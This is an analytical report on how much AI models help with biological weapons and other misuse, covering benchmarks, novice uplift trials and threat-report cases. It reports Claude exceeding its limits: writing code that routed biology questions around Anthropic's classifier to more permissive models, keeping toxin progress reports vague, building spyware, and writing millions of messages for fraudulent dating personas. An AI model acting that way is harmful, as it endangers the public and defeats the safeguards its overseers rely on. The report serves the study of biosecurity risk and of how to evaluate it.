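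Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. The company banned the accounts it had identified in all five cases, but Claude had already given substantial help in some of them. The company's classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, did not stop the work in three of the cases.

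In May 2026 the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it more harmful, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave Claude access to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later documents from the same virus research.

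Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. All of these conversations took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifier was in place on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and the uplift limited.

A customer of a different reseller used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

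The last two scientists were studying toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. One built a catalogue of natural toxins and software to optimise them. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions in its progress reports vague. Vague reports might conceal a weapons project, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished work confidential. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from information about known weapons.

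Technical conversations with a model may never reveal what the research is for. The same study can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the person asking may not know which. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

The cases show that scientists doing sensitive research wanted Claude's help enough to get around Anthropic's restrictions, and what they used it for. They do not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved with a search engine, a colleague or another company's model. Drafting a grant application in an hour probably saved a good deal of writing time, but Anthropic could see only the conversations, so it is unclear whether this led to better or faster laboratory work. Anthropic judged that one researcher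 gained little, based on the messages and what it knew about the models involved.

The cases also don't show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company did not present the cases as evidence that Claude was making a biological attack imminent.

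The dispute over tacit knowledge is largely irrelevant to these scientists, because they already have the laboratory experience that beginners lack. A classifier also can't reliably judge a specialist's intentions from a technical question. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting can establish who a scientist is and where they work, but it may be less effective against a state that runs a weapons programme under the cover of civilian research.

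## Testing technical knowledge with questions and written tasks

Evaluators cannot safely test a model by having people try to build a weapon with its advice, so they rely heavily on written tests. These need no laboratory and can keep to science that is related to weapons but less dangerous. The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions that a computer marks. In the most realistic ones, people spend hours on a task, some with a model and some without.

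### Choosing answers from a list

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, choosing methods that could be used for medicine or weapons but leaving out explicitly hazardous material. They also aimed for knowledge that is hard to find through a web search, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores.

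Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. It gets no credit for a partly correct selection. A model guessing at random would get a question with ten statements right about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with one in four for an ordinary multiple-choice question with four options.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with the company's first model, gives scores for 13 models that anyone can download. The company used the 107 questions that don't need a picture from the 279 in the July 2026 version of VCT, and ran each model three times without tools. It also used two other tests with the same marking rule.

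| Test | Subject | Human comparison score | Best of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only questions | Laboratory work with viruses | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% |

For the VCT, the human score is the experts' score on the same text-only questions. For the other two tests, SecureBio says only that the human score is higher than the median expert's score on questions matched to that expert's field. TakeOverBench lists a VCT score of 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, a proprietary model that Anthropic has since superseded. That score may cover a different set of questions, so it doesn't show that downloadable models have overtaken Claude Opus 4.5.

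All-or-nothing marking widens the gaps between scores, so a model can score more than twice as high as the experts without knowing nearly twice as much. Suppose every question had seven statements. An expert who judged each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time would get the whole question right in 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of cases. A model that judged 92 per cent of the statements correctly would score 0.92⁷, or 56 per cent. This is only an illustration, because real questions vary in length and mistakes within a question are probably related.

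The VCT measures whether a model can recognise correct statements about a problem that somebody else has described clearly. It doesn't show whether the model would have come up with those statements itself, or whether a reader could use them. It also doesn't measure refusals separately. Reflection AI marked any answer that didn't match as wrong, so a model that declined a question would appear not to know the answer.

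The risk implied by a score also depends on what the model is compared with. Reflection AI's model, Beam, beat the VCT experts by about 31 percentage points, yet the company rated its effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited". That rating compares Beam with similar downloadable models, several of which scored about as well. A comparison with what a novice could do using only the internet might lead to a different conclusion.

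LAB-Bench, first published in 2024, covers everyday biology research. Its questions involve finding facts in papers, reading figures and tables, searching databases, working with DNA sequences, planning experiments that copy pieces of DNA, and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Each question has one correct option. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models have come close to full marks or surpassed people on several parts. For example, models now score above the human level on the DNA-copying scenarios, although Laurent and colleagues attach caveats to that comparison.

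The replacement for LAB-Bench has more than 1,900 tasks in much the same areas. Most require the model to write its own answer, and many require it to find the right paper or file first. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original. They therefore probably did well on LAB-Bench partly because it gave them options to choose from or supplied the relevant figure. But most of the questions are also new, so the change of format may not explain the whole drop.

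### Marking free answers

In a free-answer test, the model writes an answer to each question, and graders compare it with a rubric. World-Class Biology, for example, has 96 questions about interpreting research findings. For each one, experts wrote a reference explanation and a rubric listing what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors count against it. When Reflection AI ran the test, three language models applied the rubric, and the majority decided whether each answer was correct. The best of the 13 models tested scored 47.9 per cent. According to SecureBio, biologists with doctorates score below 14 per cent on average.

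An expert grader can recognise a good answer that the rubric doesn't cover, but experts are expensive and slow. Model graders can mark thousands of answers, but they may accept a fluent answer that an expert would reject. All three of Reflection AI's graders were also among the 13 models it was ranking. Giving them the experts' rubric limits the room for bias, but the overlap is still a good reason to have people check a sample of the marks.

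Refusals make free-answer scores harder to interpret too. Beam declined 4.9 per cent of the World-Class Biology questions and scored 37.9 per cent overall, or 39.8 per cent excluding refusals. The overall score may understate the model's knowledge, but the score excluding refusals is harder to compare with other models' scores because each model may have declined different questions.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its questions private, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Its two sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each contain more than 280 open-ended questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first outscored the biologists in early 2024, and by the time of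 the report the best models' scores were up to 60 per cent higher in relative terms, or about 61 per cent.

The low expert scores can also be misleading, because writers of these tests look for difficult questions. A biologist who scores 38 per cent may still be very good at the job, where experts can choose which problems to work on and ask colleagues about the rest.

### Troubleshooting questions

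Troubleshooting questions are closer to the help a struggling beginner would need. The model is given a description of a failed experiment and has to explain what went wrong. For LABBench2, biologists introduced an error into real procedures that would clearly ruin the result, such as a changed temperature. They described the failed result and asked for an error that would explain it.

The instructions ask for only one error because models tend to suggest several possible changes. A list of ten might include the right one, but a person in a laboratory would have to try them in turn, and each attempt could take days.

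AISI also has a set of open-ended troubleshooting questions, on which experts scored 44 per cent in biology and 38 per cent in chemistry. A model first outscored the experts in mid-2024. By late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested outscored them, and the best model's biology score was almost 90 per cent higher than the experts', which puts it at a little over 80 per cent. Language models graded these answers too, and AISI says checking such graders remains a significant part of its work.

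Some of AISI's questions include photographs, for example of a dish of bacteria or an instrument reading, and are worded the way a novice would ask for advice. Experts scored between 42 and 64 per cent on three tasks of this kind. Models gave far worse answers than a doctoral student until mid-2025, when they first outscored the experts.

Even a question with a photograph gives the model an advantage that it may not have in practice. The question's writer knew what had gone wrong and could include the necessary clue, which a novice asking for help may be unable to do. In a conversation, however, the model could ask for missing information, which a test that allows only one reply doesn't measure. The score may therefore overstate or understate how much the model would help in practice. The comparison with experts has a similar weakness, because an expert at the bench could look at the experiment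 instead of depending on a written description.

### Early studies of people using models

Evaluators have to test a model with users to find out whether it helps anyone. Two studies did this in early 2024. In one, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest gave 12 teams of three people seven weeks to plan a hypothetical attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans for feasibility, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

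OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of each group GPT-4 as well as internet access. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, also from early 2024, is a weaker precedent for biology because it reports no biology test. It tested the Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, cybersecurity, and the ability to copy themselves and reason about themselves. The researchers saw early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

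The RAND and OpenAI results were weak evidence of safety even at the time. With only 12 teams, a fairly large benefit could go undetected. The models tested are also long out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. These are overall judgements based on several kinds of test, so they are not directly comparable with the 2024 experiments.

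### Novices on eight sets of tasks

In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published a more direct successor to those experiments, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, including the VCT, LAB-Bench, World-Class Biology and the two other tests in the table above. The novices did all the work on a computer.

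Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the written questions. They alternated between using language models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. People had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with access to models could use several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and check one against another.

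Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success rather than the success rates. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so the ratio of success rates is about 3.5. The improvement is large by either measure, but novices with models still gave far more wrong answers than right ones.

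Models helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task, on which people with models averaged 53 per cent and people without them 58, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups had received the key research paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model, because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right information. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so its scores are less reliable than the others.

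Four of the sets have scores from experts, who also had the internet but no models. The assisted novices outscored them on three of the four. The novices scored 28 per cent on the VCT against the experts' 22, and 41 per cent on the human pathogen test against 31. The experts did better in molecular biology, by 33 per cent to 25. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could spend up to an hour and a half in these three tests. The result shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore an expert with much less time on a written test, but it is weaker evidence of how they would compare with equal time.

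Two features of the study limit how far its results extend. Only ten people answered the written questions, usually two to a question, so a few people's habits could have affected the averages. The novices also could not reliably tell when their answers were right, which somebody planning real work would need to know. When people with models said they were 100 per cent confident, they scored only about 45 per cent on average, compared with 35 per cent for equally confident people without models.

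### When the model does better alone

Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices using one scored 25 per cent. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 61 and 42 per cent.

The novices seem to have trusted the models too little. Most tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. A person who knows little biology may reject a correct answer when checking it, or choose the wrong answer when two models disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Refusals are a less likely explanation, because only about a tenth of the participants mentioned difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

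Part of the gap may also arise because, for many of the tests, Zhang and colleagues compared the novices with the model that turned out, after marking, to have scored highest on its own. The participants divided their messages among several models and could not know which was strongest on a given test. For the human pathogen questions, the text gives the average score of the models alone, which almost equals the assisted novices' score.

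Vaccaro and colleagues' three-way comparison, which includes the model alone, separates what a model can do from what an untrained person gets out of it. An experiment with only the two groups of novices would have shown a large benefit but missed the additional correct answers that the models could have supplied. The assisted novices' score estimates what beginners achieve with their present habits, and it could rise without any change to the model. Evaluators can check whether it does by training some participants to use the models well, or by letting them practise first. This is a form of elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out a model's best performance.

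Novices assisted by a model can also score higher than the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the assisted novices scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on such open-ended questions. The difference may instead be due to leaked questions. A few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early for that reason.

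Written questions also work poorly in studies of people if participants can paste them into a model and copy out the replies, because the scores then depend mostly on the model and on the participants' willingness to copy. A task would be more informative if it required something only the participant could provide, such as an observation from their own experiment.

### Writing a laboratory protocol

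Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to real work than answering separate questions. The writer has to choose a method and put all the steps together, and one missing step can make the rest useless. AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for viral recovery, a dual-use laboratory procedure. Some used leading models, while a comparison group had only the internet.

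AISI marks protocols of this kind out of ten for feasibility. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component, so the experiment could not work. To check the scores, AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. The non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as making success "almost five times more likely". That would be roughly true only if hardly anyone in the internet group had succeeded. The same odds ratio can correspond to very different changes in the success rate. AISI's summary of the study doesn't give the two groups' rates, but the arithmetic for some invented ones shows the range:

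| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with a model | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The third row, for example, starts with 20 successes for every 80 failures, which gives odds of 0.25. Multiplying these by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 1.175 ÷ 2.175, or 54 per cent. If more than about 21 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, a success rate 4.7 times as high would exceed 100 per cent.

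A rise from 1 to 4.5 per cent would leave nearly all non-experts unable to write a feasible protocol, while a rise from 20 to 54 per cent would mean that most of them could. The confidence interval excludes an odds ratio of one, so the study is good evidence that models helped with the writing, but the odds ratio alone doesn't show how large the rise was.

According to AISI, models had been producing feasible protocols for some experiments by themselves since late 2024. Some participants may therefore have succeeded by submitting what the model wrote without understanding much of it. Their lack of understanding doesn't affect the mark for a written protocol, but it could matter a great deal to someone who then had to follow the instructions.

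## What happened when novices used models in a laboratory

A person can write a good protocol without touching laboratory equipment, so researchers have to put novices in a laboratory to learn whether models help them carry one out. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) call it the largest and longest of its kind.

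OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew how much of that ability a beginner could use by chatting with a model.

### How the trial worked

The participants were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, although about half were studying a biological subject. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where the population average is 100.

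An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with access to the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use models before being assigned to a group.

The laboratory was fully equipped. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and a list of materials that included some irrelevant ones. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could consult an expert, and they blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four people in that group later reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them from the analysis did not change any conclusion. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample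 came from.

The study had five tasks. The first, a warm-up, was to handle very small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, the core tasks, were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was to measure a quantity of RNA. The core tasks broadly resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them biologically unconnected and used low-risk materials, so nobody made anything dangerous.

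People in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the classifiers can't explain a poor result.

Hong and colleagues describe which models and websites each group could use, but they do not specify whether the models' own web search and code tools were on, which leaves some doubt about how far the trial tested text alone. Search would probably have made little difference to the comparison, because people in both groups could search the web themselves. Running code could have mattered more in the DNA task, which involves analysing sequences on a computer before the laboratory work. In all five tasks, people operated the equipment and performed the last step, so for the physical work at least, the trial measured what people could do with a model's advice.

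### Few people finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without models (6.6 per cent). These figures include 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
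| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no difference, so none of these results is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers had set their threshold at 5 per cent, and they tested only for improvement, which makes the threshold easier to reach than testing for a difference in either direction.

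Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of the model group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 per cent of the control group, and the P value fell to 0.025. This result is less convincing than it sounds because people who find a task hopeless may stop coming, so those who remain in each group may no longer be comparable. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the extra chances of a false positive, reasoning that each task measured a separate skill. Still, the model group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, so a modest real benefit seems more likely than not.

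Part of the model group's lead in virus production may carry over from cell culture, because participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt to produce virus.

### What the intervals do and do not rule out

The interval for the core tasks, 0.24 to 2.62, is very wide. The results are compatible with models having cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half, so they don't show that models had no effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

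The difference in percentage points is more informative than the risk ratio. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. Before the results were known, a panel of biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without. That predicted gain of 15 points is well outside the interval, but the predicted risk ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval for the risk ratio.

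The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to finish these tasks in eight weeks, but it does not reliably show whether the models doubled a small chance of finishing.

The researchers had expected the tasks to be easier, and chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had little statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists). If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent.

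### Progress short of success

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one Bayesian analysis that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between participants. It assumes that the effects of language models on different tasks are related, so it uses the results on each task to help estimate the effects on the others.

The combined analysis estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Given the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that it is above 1. (The upper limit happens to be the same as the one for the core tasks, but the two intervals describe different things.) A threefold improvement on a typical task is therefore unlikely, but a doubling or a small decline is possible.

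The same analysis estimated the ratio for completing the core tasks at 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate was higher because the analysis drew on the individual tasks, where the model group mostly did better, and gave less weight to the few people who finished everything. This is a reasonable way to treat such small numbers, but the researchers devised the analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

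Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence that models helped than it would be if the steps were independent, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead. When they allowed for this by looking at how far each person got, they estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent that models had helped, depending on the task.

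Getting further is a real benefit, because someone who is close to finishing might succeed with more time. But partial progress does not produce a virus, and most people in both groups were still far from completing the core tasks when the trial ended.

### A small pilot at Los Alamos

An earlier laboratory experiment with far fewer people had similar results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience of laboratory biology. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Their task, which took about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein.

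Three of the five people with the model completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had completed the task. Chemical analysis then confirmed the right protein for three people in the model group and two in the group without it.

These differences are weak evidence that the model helped. If it had no effect, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the totals do not show what people could have done by themselves. The researchers acknowledged that the task was too easy to separate the groups well. They described the results as consistent with uplift and said that measuring it would take more participants.

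This pilot was not strictly a test of text alone either, because the researchers encouraged participants to use o1's "deep research" mode, in which the model searches the web at length and writes a report. Participants complained that the answers were too long and slowed them down.

The most useful observations came from the preparatory work, in which volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An expert would ignore such advice, but a beginner may spend time looking for it. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies of this kind should focus more on recording where people go wrong and less on statistical significance.

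### Where the DNA assembly attempts failed

SecureBio and RAND did much the same with Active Site's records. Their reanalysis, published in November 2026, concentrated on DNA assembly, the one task on which the model group had done worse. Participants first had to work at a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them, before doing the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues expected models to be particularly useful for the computer work.

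Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and according to the trial's records, 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 people succeeded, so most of the failures at first appeared to have happened during the laboratory work.

The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had chosen a combination that could not work, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 succeeded.

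| Who is counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the model group | 12 of 77 | 16% |
| People who requested materials | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| People whose last attempt used a workable plan | 12 of 29 | 41% |

Twelve of 77 is the success rate among everyone given access to models, including those who gave up, never started or chose badly. Of the three rates, only this one should be compared with the internet group's 14 of 76, because random assignment made those two groups alike at the start. Twelve of 60 leaves out the people who never asked for materials. Twelve of 29 is closer to measuring how well people did the laboratory work once they had a sound plan.

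The difference between the 41 per cent and the internet group's 18 per cent does not show that models more than doubled success, because nobody assigned the 29 people to have a workable plan. Their plans resulted from their own choices during the trial, and they may have been more careful, more persistent or better at biology than the others. So the people with bad plans might not have succeeded 41 per cent of the time even if someone had corrected their plans. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for the laboratory work "could be as high as 41%", and that they cannot tell how many of the others would have failed anyway.

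Counting only the last attempt may also exaggerate the number of planning failures. Someone who started with a good plan, made a mistake carrying it out in the laboratory and then tried a worse plan would count as a planning failure.

### Poor advice and missing skill

Models of the same generation had helped novices much more on written tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with access to models including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models' age alone therefore can't explain why they helped so much less in Active Site's laboratory. Either the models' advice was worse than the written tests suggested, or the participants could not carry it out.

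The DNA task gives the best evidence on this because the reanalysis shows roughly where people stopped. Of the 65 people in the model group who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 ended with an unworkable plan, and 17 had a workable plan but did not succeed with it.

A rough calculation suggests that bad planning and failure in the laboratory prevented about the same number of successes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32 per cent of the group, which is twice the actual figure. If the plans had stayed as they were but everyone with a workable one had carried it out successfully, 29 would have finished, or 38 per cent. Both estimates are generous, the first because it assumes that the people with bad plans were just as capable in the laboratory as the others.

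Chat records from the trial support the view that the models' advice was part of the problem. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but the two groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

The results across tasks also suggest that a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. If it were, models should help most with computer work and least with work that depends on a steady hand and a trained eye. But the clearest sign of benefit was in cell culture, which requires cleanliness and an ability to judge by sight whether cells are healthy, and the model group fell behind on the DNA task, which involved the most computer work. Step-by-step instructions for cell culture are widely available and the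 models could reproduce them, while the DNA task required an answer specific to the materials on the list.

The cell culture results also support the argument by Jia and colleagues, in the dispute over tacit knowledge, that inexperience is a weak barrier to basic techniques. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher or a model, well above what the researchers had expected for a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. That support does not extend to harder techniques, since fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at DNA assembly or virus production.

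Lack of skill was clearly still a problem, though. Seventeen people had a workable plan for DNA assembly and still failed, although some of them may have run out of time or received bad advice later on. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows how a movement should look. Even with better advice on DNA assembly, no more than 18 per cent of the model group could have completed all three tasks, because only 18 per cent succeeded in producing the virus.

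Participants may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used them, and about 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph, though photographs might have helped identify what had gone wrong. Yet participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. By the end of the trial, people with models thought them less useful than they had in the second week, while people without them had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

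It is hard to tell whether a novice failed because the model gave bad advice or because the novice used it badly, since vague questions often get wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed poorly when given low-quality prompts. An expert who described the problem properly might have got the right pieces of DNA from the same model. The remedy could be either a better model or a better-trained user.

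Poor advice seems to explain much of the DNA assembly results, but less of the results of the trial as a whole. No one has published a comparable count of where the virus production attempts failed, so the cause of those failures is less certain.

### What newer models might change

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the DNA task. A 2026 model recommended the right pieces and the right method, both of which a typical mid-2025 model got wrong. The newer models also handled badly written questions much better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

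However, better advice removes only one of the obstacles, and it may not be reliably better. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of tests published in October, measures how well models plan complete pieces of DNA assembly work. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27 per cent of the tasks that required it to develop a protocol. Even with ten attempts at each of these 50 tasks, it failed to solve 14. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, but contained errors that only someone who already knew the subject would notice.

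Ten attempts produced at least one good plan for 36 of the 50 tasks, but a novice would have no easy way to tell it from the bad ones without trying them in the laboratory. These tasks may also be harder than the trial's task, which Active Site had simplified. A 2026 model could therefore solve the trial's task and still fail most of the new test.

A new trial would also have to account for what the first one left out. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and a model might help with either. They also could not study the tasks outside their sessions, as a determined person would. These conditions applied to both groups, so they may have changed each group's success rate more than the difference between the groups. The METR post says it is still unclear whether trials like this overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

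The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any particular model, and using them to check what the quicker written tests predict. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the experiment.

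## Code, fraud messages and discoveries that people put to use

In the laboratory trial, a model's advice was useful only as far as a beginner could apply it. A finished program or fraudulent message leaves the user much less to do, but the user still has to supply whatever the model can't write.

### What the user still has to supply

Someone with a malicious program needs a way to get it onto a victim's computer, and usually a server to receive what it steals. One operator in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report used free Claude accounts to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude did engineering and testing but left live operations to the operator. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the purpose was harder to see.

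A Chinese company built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. The apps gave it what a fraudster needs, which is victims, believable identities and a way to collect money. Claude helped to build the apps and wrote the messages of more than 4,700 invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting after using up an allowance. The company hired real people for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls, and mixed their profiles in with the invented ones.

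Claude mainly saved this company labour. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person writing two messages a minute for eight hours a day would send 960, so sending as many would have taken about 175 people working every day. Nothing in a single conversation revealed the fraud, because Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app.

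Propaganda needs accounts to publish it and an audience to read it, and the audience seems harder to get. Anthropic rated the reach of its influence cases on a six-point scale, where 1 means the material stayed within a single community on a single platform. An operator in Kenya who had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 scored 1. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites and scored 2. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic scored 4, helped by a local radio station that broadcast the material every day.

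Claude could write for all three operations, but only the third had an established outlet. Anthropic found the same pattern across its nine influence cases. Most of the content drew little or no real engagement, and the rest reached its widest audience through state media. Engagement may have been low partly because Anthropic shut some operations down before they could build an audience. The scale measures only how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

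### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Most of the activity was in the preparatory stages of an attack. Claude wrote malicious software for 560 accounts (67.3 per cent). Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude for "lateral movement", which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

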